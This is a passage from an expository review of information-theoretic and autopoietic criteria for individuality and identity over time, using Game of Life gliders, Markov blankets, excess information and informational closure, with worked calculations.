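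Biehl and colleagues expected their results to carry over to full integration, but called them inconclusive about tracking structures that matter for agents. They had hoped to find well-known patterns such as the blinker. But on a 4 by 4 grid with joined edges, any two cells have at most one cell between them, and the resulting strong dependencies may make it pointless to look for a boundary. A glider breaks up at the first step on this grid, because a dead cell on its right gains a third live neighbour from the glider's left side.

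### The cost of an exact calculation

The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the grid. A grid of $n$ cells has $2^n$ states, which is 65,536 for 4 by 4 cells, about 34 million for 5 by 5 and about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ for 7 by 7. The number of partitions depends on the size of the pattern and grows faster than exponentially. A pattern of 20 cells has about $5 \times 10^{13}$ partitions, and one of 50 cells has about $2 \times 10^{47}$. A search for all ι-entities would have to repeat the calculation for every candidate pattern.

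Biehl and colleagues (2017) estimate that storing the probability of every trajectory of a 7 by 7 grid over three time steps, with 147 cells in all, would take around $10^{30}$ petabytes. This naive figure includes many trajectories that are impossible under a deterministic rule. Because the first step determines the later ones, only its $2^{49}$ possible states need to be counted, but this doesn't reduce the number of partitions.

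Biehl and colleagues have approximated CLI only by using the finest partition. Any selection of partitions gives an upper limit for CLI, so a partial search can rule out a pattern but cannot confirm one. Testing all divisions into two blocks would give a closer approximation, but a pattern of 48 cells has about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ of them. Symmetry helps a little, because Biehl proves in his thesis how SLI behaves under permutations of the cells, so partitions that are mirror images may need only one calculation. Biehl and colleagues doubt that cleverer methods will make reasonably large systems manageable, and suggest that formal proofs are more promising.

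They wanted to test the glider, the block and the blinker, but the computation was infeasible. A year later, Biehl still treated the claim that gliders are ι-entities as hypothetical. No one seems to have published the CLI of a glider since.

### One step of a glider, worked out by hand

A proof is possible for a single step, if the glider is part of a random starting grid in which each cell is alive with probability one half. The calculation below is not from the literature. The pattern fixes 33 cells at time 0 and 16 cells at time 1, and a question mark stands for a cell that it leaves out:

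```
time 0     time 1
?....?     ??????
..#...     ?....?
...#..     ?#.#.?
.###..     ?.##.?
......     ?.#..?
.....?     ??????
```

The 33 earlier cells are independent of each other, and together they guarantee all 16 later ones. The pattern therefore has probability $2^{-33}$. A block's probability is one half for each of its earlier cells, times the chance of its later cells given those earlier ones. The halves cancel, and for any partition $\pi$ the SLI is

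$$\mathrm{mi}_\pi = \sum_{b \in \pi} -\log_2 p(\text{later cells of } b \mid \text{earlier cells of } b)$$

No term in this sum can be negative. The SLI is zero only if the earlier cells in every block guarantee the later cells in the same block. The values for some divisions are:

| Division | SLI |
|---|---|
| One earlier cell, live or dead, from the rest | 1 bit |
| One later live cell from the rest | 1.87 bits |
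| One later dead cell from the rest | 0.46 bits |
| Time 0 from time 1 | more than 1.87 bits |
| Left half from right half, over both steps | 5.4 bits |
| Every cell separate | 14.4 bits |

The cut between the time slices gives the information content of the whole later slice, which must be more than the 1.87 bits of a single live cell and is probably much more. The cut through the body runs down the middle of the square and separates three live cells from the other two at both times. The left half has only a 7 in 64 chance of reaching the correct state without the right half, and the right half has a 14 in 64 chance without the left.

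No other division gives zero. For eleven of the sixteen later cells, one more live neighbour at time 0 would have changed the result. In a division that gave zero, each of these eleven would have to be in the same block as all its dead neighbours, or its value would be uncertain. Their neighbourhoods overlap, so all eleven would be in one block with every dead cell of time 0. The later cells that are born or survive would then bring in the five live cells of time 0. Any later cell still outside this block would have no earlier cells to guarantee its value, so it would have to join too, leaving nothing for a second block. The CLI is therefore positive, and at most 0.46 bits, so this one step of a glider is an ι-entity.

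Of the 33 earlier cells, 28 are dead, and each matters as much as a live one. If the cell two places to the right of the glider's bottom row were alive, two dead cells next to the glider would have a third live neighbour and come alive, and the next shape would be wrong. The dead cells that matter form a margin one cell wide behind the glider and two cells wide ahead of it, where some dead cells already have two live neighbours.

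The pattern also has to leave out the three missing corners. A live cell in one of them would not change the later square. If we add even one of these corners to the pattern, separating it from the rest gives an SLI of zero, and the pattern fails for the same reason as the full description of a birth. Randall Beer's method of drawing the glider's boundary is broadly similar. As Biehl and colleagues describe it, he looks for the surrounding cells that have to be fixed for the glider's organisation to recur.

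### Longer histories

In a pattern that follows a glider through its whole four-step cycle, cells at the edges can depend on cells outside the pattern. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proves that to determine a region after $t$ steps, it is enough to know the cells in the region expanded $t$ times, where each expansion adds every cell that can directly affect it. In the Game of Life, each expansion adds a margin one cell wide. A 6 by 6 square therefore determines only the 4 by 4 square at its centre one step later, and only the central 2 by 2 square after two steps, unless its particular values determine more.

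One could start with a slice wide enough to determine all the later ones. Determining a 4 by 4 square four steps ahead may require up to 12 by 12 cells. The formula above still holds for such a pattern, so its SLI is never negative, and it can fail the criterion only if it contains parts that are independent of each other. But most of the pattern would be the glider's past surroundings.

A pattern that keeps the same width and moves with the glider is closer to what people mean by a glider. The cells at the edge of each new slice then depend partly on cells outside the pattern. This does not rule the pattern out, because its parts only have to make each other more probable, not certain. Suppose again that the first slice lies in a random grid. An average cell has a 73 per cent probability of being dead one step later. The earlier slice raises this to 88 per cent for a cell on an empty side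 of the square, which has three unknown neighbours, but lowers it to 69 per cent for a cell in an empty corner, which has five. If the pattern consisted of just that slice and the later corner cell, its SLI for the cut between them would be −0.08 bits.

In the full pattern, the other cells of the new slice also provide evidence about what lies outside, which could change the result in either direction. Leaving out the corners might also help. Only a calculation could show whether a glider of constant width passes.

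The cut between time slices is unlikely to be the problem, because a glider's shape is rare and a glider one step earlier makes it far more probable. Results for a related measure, effective information, give some support for this. *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (Balduzzi, 2011) calculates how much the state of one region reveals about earlier states, for different groupings of the cells around a glider. Effective information was highest when the later region lay exactly on the glider's path. However, this measure is not CLI, and it does not test whether each cell of the glider belongs.

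A single dead cell in the margin is more likely to limit the glider's CLI. On a settled grid, most cells are dead, so the rest of the glider can raise the probability of a dead cell only slightly. With 7 per cent of cells alive, as on the 4 by 4 grid, the CLI of a glider with any margin could not exceed 0.11 bits, however strongly its live cells depend on each other.

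## Identity over time: matching time slices or judging the whole pattern

A single step of a glider can be an ι-entity, but people who watch the Game of Life follow the same glider for hundreds of steps. One way to define what they follow, slice matching, is to find the things on the grid at each step and then use a rule to link each one to something at the next step. The alternative is to take a pattern that spans many steps and ask whether the whole pattern is one entity. If it is, its time slices belong to the same entity because they are parts of that pattern, so no matching rule is needed.

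### Endurance and perdurance

Philosophers have long argued about how a thing can change and still be the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) presents the problem as two statements that both seem true. The first is that if an object changes, what exists afterwards is not literally the same thing as before. The second is that if it is not the same thing, no object has changed and one has replaced another.

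*Persistence and Change* quotes David Lewis's 1986 definitions of two ways a thing can persist. A thing endures if it is wholly present at more than one time. It perdures if it has different temporal parts at different times, none of them wholly present at more than one time. A perduring thing changes by having temporal parts that differ, as a road narrows by having a wide part and a narrow part.

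A spatiotemporal pattern perdures by construction, since its time slices are its temporal parts. Biehl accepts this description but stays out of the philosophical dispute. Settling it in favor of temporal parts would still leave open how the temporal parts of a single object are related, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* lists as a further question for people who already believe in them. An animal's morning and afternoon parts belong together in a way that its morning part and a tree's afternoon part do not. CLI is one proposal for explaining this difference.

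Slice matching is compatible with endurance, because it finds a complete glider at every step, but the rule that links the slices could just as well be joining temporal parts. Slice matching also fits the stage view, a rival theory on which an ordinary thing is a momentary stage with counterparts at other times (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Persistence in Time*).

*How to Endure* argues against using temporal parts to distinguish endurance from perdurance, and proposes that an object endures if each moment of its existence is enough to determine which object it is. Gliders seem to fail this test. Different grids can have the same successor, so we may not be able to tell from a grid with one glider whether the glider travelled there or came out of a collision a few steps earlier. If those would be different gliders, the present state alone doesn't determine which one this is.

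### Scores for single cells

Much of the work on structures in cellular automata detects them but does not match them from one time slice to the next. Shalizi and colleagues, in *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (2006), presented two filters that work without a prior description of the structures. Local sensitivity adapts a standard measure of how fast small disturbances grow. Local statistical complexity is the amount of information from a cell's past light cone (the earlier cells that could have influenced it) required for the best possible prediction of events around the cell. Both filters picked out moving particles and the uniform domains between them in several kinds of cellular automata.

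Lizier and colleagues (2008) and Flecker and colleagues (2011) built filters from other information measures. Each filter replaces the state of every cell at every time step with a score. Gliders stand out clearly in the filtered history, but we cannot tell from the scores which high-scoring cells at one step belong with which at the next.

One could set a threshold and count all the cells above it as one entity, but Biehl objects that this would often merge everything the filter highlights. Joining only neighbouring cells would be better, since an isolated glider would then form one connected track. But two gliders that touch once would count as a single entity, including their entire tracks before and after the contact. The filters' designers wanted to find coherent structures and study how they compute, not to say which of them persist, so these problems are not faults in the filters.

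Integrated information theory has a similar gap, because it looks for integrated groups of units at one time. One could first combine variables from different times into coarser variables, as Hoel and colleagues did in 2013, and then look for integrated groups among those. Biehl points out that this restricts which entities the method can find. If one coarse variable combines cell 1 at the first step with cell 2 at the second, any entity that includes cell 1 at the first step must also include cell 2 at the second. The method can then capture something that moves from cell 1 to cell 2, but not something that, in another history, stays in cell 1.

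### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket separates the inside of a thing from its surroundings. If $z$ stands for the variables inside, $s$ for those outside and $b$ for the blanket, then

$$p(s, z \mid b) = p(s \mid b)\,p(z \mid b)$$

Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. This seems like a natural way to define a boundary, and it is central to the free energy principle, Karl Friston's general theory of things that persist.

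Friston's 2013 simulation, as Biehl describes it, contains 128 particles that interact only at short range. A matrix $A(t)$ records which pairs came close enough to interact in the 256 seconds before time $t$. The blanket matrix is $A + A^{\mathsf T} + A^{\mathsf T}A$, which also connects particles that affect a common third one. Its leading eigenvector gives each particle a score, and the highest scores mark the most interconnected cluster. Friston takes the eight highest-scoring particles as the inside and the particles that interact with them as the blanket.

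Because Friston's method repeats its calculation from scratch at each moment, particles can join and leave, and the result can differ from one history to another. But it always finds exactly one inside, with eight particles. If one cluster loosens while another tightens, the inside can jump from the first to the second in a single step and keep none of its particles. The method would still treat this as the continued history of one blanket. Biehl therefore concludes that it defines identity in space but not over time.

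Biehl and colleagues doubted in 2016 that the method could follow something that moves through a field, where the same places are always neighbours. On the fixed grid of the Game of Life, $A$ would be the same in every history, so it could not show where the glider is.

### Letting the boundary move

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, address boundaries that travel or exchange their material. They start by observing that Markov blankets are far too common to define objects. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell at one step has a blanket of 42 others: the nine cells it depends on, the nine it affects, and the 24 that also affect those nine. The layout of the grid determines this blanket regardless of what the cells contain, so a cell in a glider and a cell in empty space have blankets of the same shape.

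Earlier work on the free energy principle narrowed the choice by requiring that a blanket always consist of the same elements. Beck and Ramstead object that this excludes flames and waves while still allowing any stretch of a fuse. They replace the requirement with a preference for blankets that give the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

Their model summarises the system in three groups of large-scale variables, for the environment ($s$), the boundary ($b$) and the interior ($z$). In the version they tested, these develop by a linear rule with zeros in two corners, which prevent the environment and the interior from affecting each other directly:

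$$\begin{pmatrix} s' \\ b' \\ z' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} * & * & 0 \\ * & * & * \\ 0 & * & * \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} s \\ b \\ z \end{pmatrix} + \text{constant} + \text{noise}$$

Each small element, such as a particle or a point on a fuse, also has a label at every time step that determines which group of variables drives it. Labels can change, but an element cannot pass between environment and interior without first belonging to the boundary. The algorithm estimates the labels and the rule together from a recording of the system, using a Bayesian method that favours models with few dimensions. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the best-scoring run.

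The burning fuse is the most convincing test. The algorithm was trained on 200 simulated flames, each recorded at 200 points along the fuse and at 800 moments. In the best solution, the flame is the object, its front and back edges are the boundary, and the labels move along the fuse until the flame goes out. Some runs labeled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead, but scored lower.

The algorithm commonly found two solutions for Newton's cradle, the row of hanging balls in which a swinging ball knocks out the one at the far end. In the more frequent solution, the object is whichever balls are moving, on either side, and the balls more or less at rest are the environment. The object is on the left at one moment and on the right soon afterwards, made of different balls. In the second solution, the resting balls are the boundary, the moving ball on one side is the object, and the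 moving ball on the other side is the environment. The first solution implies that the ball that swings out on the right is the same thing as the one that swung in on the left, while the second implies that it isn't. Both fit the motion well enough for the algorithm to find them repeatedly.

The two remaining tests suggest that the labels do not track individuals at all. One used the Lorenz system, in which a single point moves chaotically, circling in one region and then switching to another. The algorithm labelled the point as the object in one region and as the environment in the other. The other test used a simulated cell made of particles. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to eleven objects, and the algorithm found five: a disordered state, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus. It therefore labelled the membrane as a new object when it grew rotating extensions,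 whereas a biologist would say that the same membrane had developed. The labels seem to correspond more to kinds of behaviour than to the lifetimes of individuals, which fits the paper's emphasis on defining types of object by how their boundaries behave.

Beck and Ramstead claim to have settled the dispute over whether blankets can describe flames and organisms. Their fuse example shows that a moving blanket can follow a flame. But they justify labels by their usefulness for prediction and compression, while conceding that this version of the algorithm cannot be relied on for prediction. Its linear rule treats everything non-linear as noise, and the labels soon become uninformative without data to correct them.

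### Biehl's argument for one test across space and time

Biehl avoids the matching step because he chooses among patterns that already extend over time. His argument for CLI as the way to choose has six steps:

1. Entities are spatiotemporal patterns, so to solve the problem of identity is to choose an entity set.
2. Some patterns are better candidates than others.
3. There must then be a relation that holds between the parts of the better candidates, and that is absent or weaker in the others.
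4. In a multivariate Markov chain the mechanisms create all such relations and pattern probabilities reflect them, so a test for entities can use pattern probabilities.
5. The relation is that the parts make each other more probable, over time as well as in space. A living organism now makes it more probable that there was one nearby a moment ago and that there will be one a moment later. A piece of tree trunk now does much more for the probability of a tree a moment later than for that of a monkey's leg.
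6. Nothing in the formula for this relation depends on whether two parts lie at different places or at different times. A single condition, positive SLI for every partition, therefore covers both kinds of identity.

The last step is attractive because slice matching needs one criterion for what forms a thing at a moment and another for what continues it, and the two can conflict. CLI treats a cut between two time slices as one partition among many. Biehl also interprets SLI as the weight of evidence against the hypothesis that the parts are independent, which fits this case well. When a cell that never changes is alive at two successive steps, the SLI of 1 bit means that this is twice as probable as it would be if the steps were independent.

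Step 4 needs a qualification, because we can't always infer the mechanisms from the probabilities. If the system always starts from the same state, we can no longer tell from the distribution which cells affect which.

Step 5 is the weakest. Biehl supports it with examples and says there are certainly other candidates, but he does not compare them. The examples show that the parts of one thing raise each other's probability over time, but so do many pairs of different things. A foot makes a footprint a moment later far more probable, and the footprint is strong evidence for the foot, but the footprint is not the foot at a later time. Biehl could reply that a foot is tied more closely to the same foot a moment later than to its print. That is surely right, but then the size of the CLI matters and not just its sign, as with the arm and the rock.

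### Excess information

Balduzzi's *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* also evaluates groups of cells that may spread over several time steps, and Biehl considers its approach the closest to his own. Balduzzi's paper divides a history into units, which are the groups of interest, and two kinds of background. The ground consists of cells whose fixed values supply the starting conditions, and the channel consists of cells that pass on influence but are left out of the description.

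Grouping states by their effects can greatly simplify a history. A three-by-three square of cells has 512 possible states. Balduzzi treated two states as the same if they made no difference to a second square some distance away. As the distance grew, the number of distinct states fell to five. Four were the shapes of the glider, and the fifth included every state with the same effect as an empty square.

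Excess information measures whether a group does more than its parts. The starting point is effective information, which for a deterministic rule is

$$ei = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible inputs}}{\text{number of inputs that produce the observed output}}$$

To calculate excess information, one divides the inputs into parts and subtracts the effective information of each part alone from that of the whole. Like CLI, the measure uses the division that gives the lowest value, though Balduzzi adjusts for the size of the parts and, to save computation, considers only divisions into two. Pairs of unrelated squares scored zero. An empty patch scored below zero because its cells are redundant. A glider scored above zero, and highest when the earlier and later squares were placed to match its movement.

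The following small example, which is not from either author, shows how this differs from CLI. Cells A and B are each alive with probability one half, and a later cell C depends on both:

| Rule for C | Pattern | CLI | Excess information |
|---|---|---|---|
| alive if A and B are both alive | all three alive | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| alive if exactly one of A and B is alive | A alive, B dead, C alive | 1 bit | 1 bit |

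Under the first rule, if C is alive, then A and B were both alive. That is 1 bit about each, and considering them together adds nothing. Under the second rule, a live C gives no information about A or B alone, but 1 bit about the pair. CLI does not distinguish the two cases because the cells depend on each other in both. Excess information is positive only if the inputs work jointly, so it is a stricter criterion, and some patterns that qualify under CLI would not qualify under it.

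The measures also differ in what they divide and where their probabilities come from. CLI divides the pattern itself, whereas excess information divides the inputs to a group and so concerns its links with other groups. Balduzzi sets the inputs by intervention and weights them equally, so the result does not depend on how often they occur. This avoids the difficulty with step 4 of Biehl's argument, because the mechanisms can still be detected even if the system always starts from the same state.

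Balduzzi's proposal, however, is largely untested as a theory of identity over time. In all of his Game of Life examples, each unit lies at a single time step, so the examples do not show whether a glider's whole lifetime would count as one unit. His full definition requires comparing a vast number of ways to divide a history, and Biehl notes that nobody has done this even for a small system.

### How long one thing lasts

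Judging whole patterns also has a drawback, because a lifetime can be judged as a whole only after it ends. At step 50, one can calculate the CLI of a glider's pattern up to that point, and later steps will not change this value. But those steps will determine whether the pattern is the glider's whole life or only its first half.

The larger problem is that ι-entities overlap. For example, the cell that keeps its value belongs to one ι-entity that covers all three steps and to others that cover only two. The cell at the first step and the cell at the last belong together, since an ι-entity contains both, but these ι-entities differ in when they begin or end. To determine the individual's lifetime, we need a rule for choosing one of them.

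Choosing the largest pattern works for this cell but fails with even a little noise. In the noisy two-cell system, some patterns that cover both cells are also ι-entities, so this rule would count two nearly independent cells as one thing. Choosing the pattern with the highest CLI avoids this, but without noise all the candidates tie at 1 bit. We could combine the rules by taking the largest pattern among those with the highest CLI, which gives the expected answer in both systems.

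A slightly different cell shows the problem with the combined rule. Suppose the cell starts alive or dead with equal probability, keeps its value with probability 0.8 from time 0 to time 1 and with probability 0.98 from time 1 to time 2, and is alive at all three times. At time 1, the only candidate covers times 0 and 1 and has a CLI of 0.68 bits, so the two live slices belong to one thing. At time 2, a new candidate covers times 1 and 2 with a CLI of 0.97 bits. The pattern covering all three times has only 0.68 bits, so the rule selects the new candidate. The live cell at time 1 now counts as the start of a new thing because of a later event. A fixed CLI threshold would prevent this, but someone would have to choose it.

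Two patterns can overlap without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* discusses a cup and the "truncated cup", which is the cup without its handle. When the handle comes off, the two consist of exactly the same atoms, and it is hard to say that they were distinct before and are identical now. If we treat them as patterns, they share their later time slices but remain two patterns throughout. Counting them is still a problem, because most people would say that there is one cup on the table. Biehl leaves open whether a theory of entities should allow such overlaps, and suggests that the answer could become an axiom that narrows the choice of criterion.

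## Criteria that depend on transitions repeated over time

CLI leaves open which of several overlapping patterns is the individual. Many other definitions avoid this problem by requiring something to repeat, so that an individual begins when the repetition begins and ends when it stops. Such a criterion may require a shape that returns, a network of processes that rebuild one another, or a dependence of each state on the one before.

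### Shapes that return

The usual definition of a glider relies on its shape. Let $S_t$ be the set of live cells in a pattern at time $t$. The pattern has period $p$ and displacement $d$ if

$$S_{t+p} = S_t + d$$

at every step, where adding $d$ shifts all the cells by the same amount and $p$ is the smallest number of steps for which this works. A still life has period 1 and no displacement. Oscillators have longer periods and no displacement, and Ghassaei (2020) lists examples from the blinker, with period 2, to the pentadecathlon, with period 15. A pattern with a displacement is a spaceship, and the glider, with period 4, is the simplest one.

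The period depends on which shapes count as the same. After two steps, a glider is a mirror image of its original shape, so its period drops to 2 if reflections count as the same shape.

We can check this definition by watching a single run, without knowing any probabilities. But it does not determine what belongs to the pattern. Two distant gliders that move in the same direction together satisfy the equation. So does a glider with one live cell left out, as long as we leave out the corresponding cell in every cycle.

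Renner (2026), in *Gliders on the Stranded Cellular Automata Model*, addresses the first problem for a family of automata that model weaving. Each cell holds up to two strands. One rule determines whether a strand turns as it passes into the next row, and another determines which strand goes on top when two cross. A glider must repeat forever, move sideways, and contain no "null chain", a path of empty cells that starts between two strands and runs through a whole period without meeting a strand. A single strand can form six repeating patterns, four of which move and are therefore gliders.

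The ban on null chains excludes, for example, two neighbouring strands that travel left with a third strand one empty cell behind them. Renner rejects such cases because they consist of separate patterns that do not affect each other. However, the definition tests for a gap rather than an effect, so two strands that travel left side by side count as a glider, even though they require the same rule as one strand travelling alone. In the Game of Life, the same test could wrongly exclude patterns whose parts do affect each other, because two live cells with a dead cell between them can jointly determine what happens to the dead cell.

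### Processes that regenerate one another

A more ambitious approach comes from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-creation, which Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed to describe what all living things have in common regardless of their chemistry. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that both produces components whose interactions keep the network going (self-production) and builds and maintains its own boundary as it operates (self-individuation).

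Randall Beer has used the glider as a toy model of this idea since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). In his analysis, a process takes the states of a cell and its eight neighbours and yields the cell's next state. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, distinguish four classes: production makes a dead cell live, destruction makes a live cell dead, and the two kinds of maintenance keep a cell live or dead. Applying the rule by hand to the three standard examples gives the same counts at every step:

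| Structure | Cells produced | Cells destroyed | Live cells maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Blinker | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Glider | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each structure also has dead cells around it that must stay dead.

The next step is to connect each process to those it depends on. One process depends on another if it uses the cell that the other has just produced or maintained. In a blinker, the live centre and the two new cells form the row of three that the next round of processes needs. Those processes destroy the two outer cells and produce two more at right angles, which restores the original row.

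According to Biehl's summary of Beer's *Characterizing autopoiesis in the game of life*, a structure has organisational closure if the same relations between processes and components occur again later. The conditions necessary for this recurrence then determine the structure's boundary. Closure therefore explains why the shape returns, which the periodic definition does not.

Organisational closure is not enough to show that something is alive. In an online exchange about autopoiesis in The Observer, Conor Doherty accepted that the block is organisationally closed but said that it was "more like a rock", because it has nothing equivalent to a metabolism. The table illustrates his point, since the block neither produces nor destroys cells. The blinker and the glider do both at every step, but neither takes in or uses up anything like food.

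### The glider's network and its boundary

Beer defines the glider as 22 cells, made up of five live cells and the seventeen dead cells that touch at least one of them. A glider can appear in sixteen configurations at any place on the grid, because it has two basic forms, each form has a mirror image, and each of these can have four orientations.

In an otherwise empty grid, the dead cells at the glider's edge follow the rule with no live cells outside. If the grid contains other live cells, the outcome can depend on cells outside the glider. Beer and colleagues handle this with "partial processes", in which some of the nine cells are unknown. A partial process at a dead edge cell covers both possible outcomes, staying dead and coming alive.

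The full network has 352 processes and 5,912 dependency links. This is an average of 22 processes for each of the sixteen configurations, the same as the number of cells. Beer and colleagues also show that one can reconstruct the sixteen spatial layouts from the links alone, by fitting the processes together like a jigsaw puzzle. The network therefore contains the information about the glider's shape.

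Of the 352 processes, 32 have incoming links but no outgoing ones. They correspond to cells that the glider sheds as it moves. The glider produces or maintains these cells, but nothing in its later operation depends on them, so they are not part of the closure.

This gives a good answer to the problem of the foot and the footprint, which CLI could handle only by comparing the sizes of values. Closure requires a part both to come from the network and to contribute to it. A foot makes its print, but the foot's continued existence does not depend on the print, so the print is waste in the same sense. CLI cannot draw this distinction because it treats dependence as symmetrical.

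The method also works beyond the Game of Life. *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean automata* (Gaul, 2024) applies it to automata with larger neighbourhoods and then to a version with continuous space. Gaul studies still lifes, oscillators and moving "bugs", which he treats as generalisations of the block, blinker and glider.

### When closure lapses or changes form

Under the strict definition, a structure that loses its closure ceases to exist, even if it recovers immediately. Suppose someone switches off one cell of a block. That cell has three live neighbours, so the block is complete again one step later. The definition implies that the first block has ended and a second has begun, although most people would say the block repaired itself.

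According to Biehl, Beer considers two ways to relax the definition. The first requires only the potential for closure, so the damaged block would survive because it is about to regain its organisation. Beer worries that a series of disturbances could push a structure further and further from the organisation that was supposed to define it.

The other option is to allow any closure to continue the individual, even a different one, so that a blinker could turn into a glider and still be the same thing. A simpler case is a block with one extra live cell touching a corner diagonally:

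```
block + cell     boat
##..             ##..
##..             #.#.
..#.             .#..
....             ....
```

One step later, the five cells form a boat, which is another still life. The boat's closure follows the block's without a gap, but the block's organisation is lost. The relaxed definition treats the boat as the same individual in a new form, while the strict definition treats it as a different individual.

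Disturbed structures usually break up. *Resilient Life* (2020) disturbed a large number of autopoietic patterns in the Game of Life in various ways and found that resilience was rare. Beer and colleagues counted every possible arrangement of the two layers of cells around a glider and found that about one in 800 lets the glider survive the next step. This figure gives equal weight to every arrangement, so it understates a glider's chances on a settled grid, where most cells are dead. The rarity of survival suggests that the choice between the definitions affects few cases in practice, but it matters for organisms, which repair themselves all the time.

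This fragility is important to the theory because only something that could fall apart can maintain itself in any interesting sense. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) also use a glider to examine what makes a system precarious, and they distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. A thing is systemically fragile if it can fall apart into the material it is made of. A glider can do this, but a cell of the grid can't, because it remains a cell whatever its value.

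Closure alone defines a kind of thing rather than a particular individual, because all gliders have the same organisation. Beer counts gliders at successive steps as the same individual only if the later one lies entirely within the earlier one's light cone. His theory therefore still matches time slices, though it justifies what counts as a glider in each slice. Biehl thinks one might instead search all spatiotemporal patterns for closures and reconstruct their boundaries, which would give an entity set directly, but nobody has shown that this is possible even in principle.

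### How well a thing predicts its own next state

*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) defines an individual as a system that carries information about itself from the past into the future. The paper divides the variables into a system and its environment, and measures how much information the present state of each gives about the system's next state. It looks for a dependence that repeats over time, whatever processes cause it.

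Let $S_n$ be the state of the system at step $n$ and $E_n$ the state of the environment. Their combined information about the next state of the system can be split in two ways:

$$I(S_n,E_n;S_{n+1}) = \underbrace{I(S_{n+1};S_n)}_{A^*} + \underbrace{I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n)}_{nC}$$

$$I(S_n,E_n;S_{n+1}) = I(S_{n+1};E_n) + \underbrace{I(S_{n+1};S_n\mid E_n)}_{A}$$

Here $I$ is ordinary, averaged mutual information, and the vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The first line attributes to the system everything that one could predict from its own state, and this amount is the autonomy $A^*$. The non-closure $nC$ is what the environment adds, and a system with $nC = 0$ is informationally closed. The second line attributes to the environment everything that one could predict from the environment's state, so $A$ counts only what the system adds. Krakauer and colleagues call the first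 reading genomic determination and the second environmental determination.

The difference between the two kinds of autonomy is their third measure, non-trivial informational closure:

$$\mathrm{NTIC} = A^* - A = I(S_{n+1};E_n) - nC$$

They expect an organism to score highly on $A$ and a colony or community to score highly on NTIC.

A system and an environment of one bit each are enough to show how the measures differ. In the following cases, each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are independent except in the last row:

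| Next state of the system | $A^*$ | $nC$ | $A$ | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as its present state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copied from the environment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Same as its present state, which the environment always matches | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third row is the logical function XOR. Neither bit alone gives any information about the result, but together they determine it. Krakauer and colleagues use XOR as their standard example of synergy. They also say that NTIC should be high when an individual and its environment are in a synergistic relationship, but their formula gives a negative value for XOR. NTIC is high when the system and its environment share the same information, as in the last row, so their account of colonies doesn't seem to fit the measure.

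The last row also shows that the measures cannot reveal causes. If the system copied the environment instead of keeping its own value, the numbers in the row would not change. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that information shared by both sides can be attributed to either, and suggest that a finer decomposition might resolve this. Beer's networks do not have this problem because he derives them from the rule itself.

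To find an individual's boundary, one starts with a small system and adds variables one at a time. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, the new variable probably belongs to the individual. If autonomy doesn't rise, the variable was part of the environment. Autonomy is not a sufficient guide, however, because it can never fall when the system grows. For example, one of the two unconnected cells that keep their values has an $A^*$ of 1 bit, and both together have 2 bits. Requiring non-closure to fall prevents merging the cells, because non-closure is already zero for one cell. CLI also prevents it, since the pattern of both cells has a CLI of zero.

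These measures require repeated transitions because one has to estimate their averages from a recording. Krakauer and colleagues imagine visitors to an exoplanet who identify individuals from a quantitative survey, with little knowledge of what life there looks like. They could estimate how well one state predicts the next only if similar transitions occurred many times and the dependence between states stayed roughly the same. The result would also depend on the interval between measurements, since very short or very long intervals may hide the regularities.

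### A history in which nothing recurs

Suppose a system starts in one of eight equally likely states, numbered 1 to 8. At the first step, each of these leads to a different new state from 9 to 16, and at the second step each of those leads to a different state from 17 to 24. One possible run is 3, 12, 17. No state or transition occurs twice in it, but the local mutual information between the first two states is

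$$\log_2\frac{1/8}{1/8 \times 1/8} = 3 \text{ bits}$$

The same holds for the next two states, and the CLI of the whole run is also 3 bits. The run is therefore an ι-entity, though it has no period and no network of processes that regenerates itself. The formula for $A^*$ also gives 3 bits if we average over all eight histories. But someone who had recorded only this run could not estimate $A^*$, because they would have seen each transition at most once.

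This CLI result cannot be calculated from the run alone either. Under a different law, all eight starting states might lead to 12 and then to 17. The run 3, 12, 17 could still occur, but the local information would be zero because state 12 would be certain whatever came before it. CLI needs no repetition within a history only because it compares that history with others that could have happened. An observer who knows neither the law nor the starting distribution would have to see many runs, which is also a kind of repetition.

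A strong connection between successive states is also not enough to make something a single thing. Suppose the eight states are the values of three cells, and each cell passes its value to a separate new cell. The two time slices still share 3 bits, but the pattern splits into three independent pairs, so its CLI is zero. The CLI can be positive if the rule mixes the cells. Suppose the first new cell is alive if exactly one of the first two old cells is, the second if exactly one of the last two is, and the third if an odd number of all three are. The slices again share 3 bits, but the CLI is 1 bit.

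### Self-maintenance and things that change

The strongest argument for requiring repetition is that it explains why some things last. A glider exists at step 1,000 because its processes have restored the conditions for their own recurrence 250 times. CLI can show that the slices belong together, but it does not test whether any process maintains the pattern. The hand-calculated birth pattern, in which three live neighbours produce a live cell, is an ι-entity although it covers a single step and maintains nothing. A bacterium and its decaying remains may also belong to one ι-entity, since each makes the other more probable, even though most biologists would say that the bacterium no longer exists.

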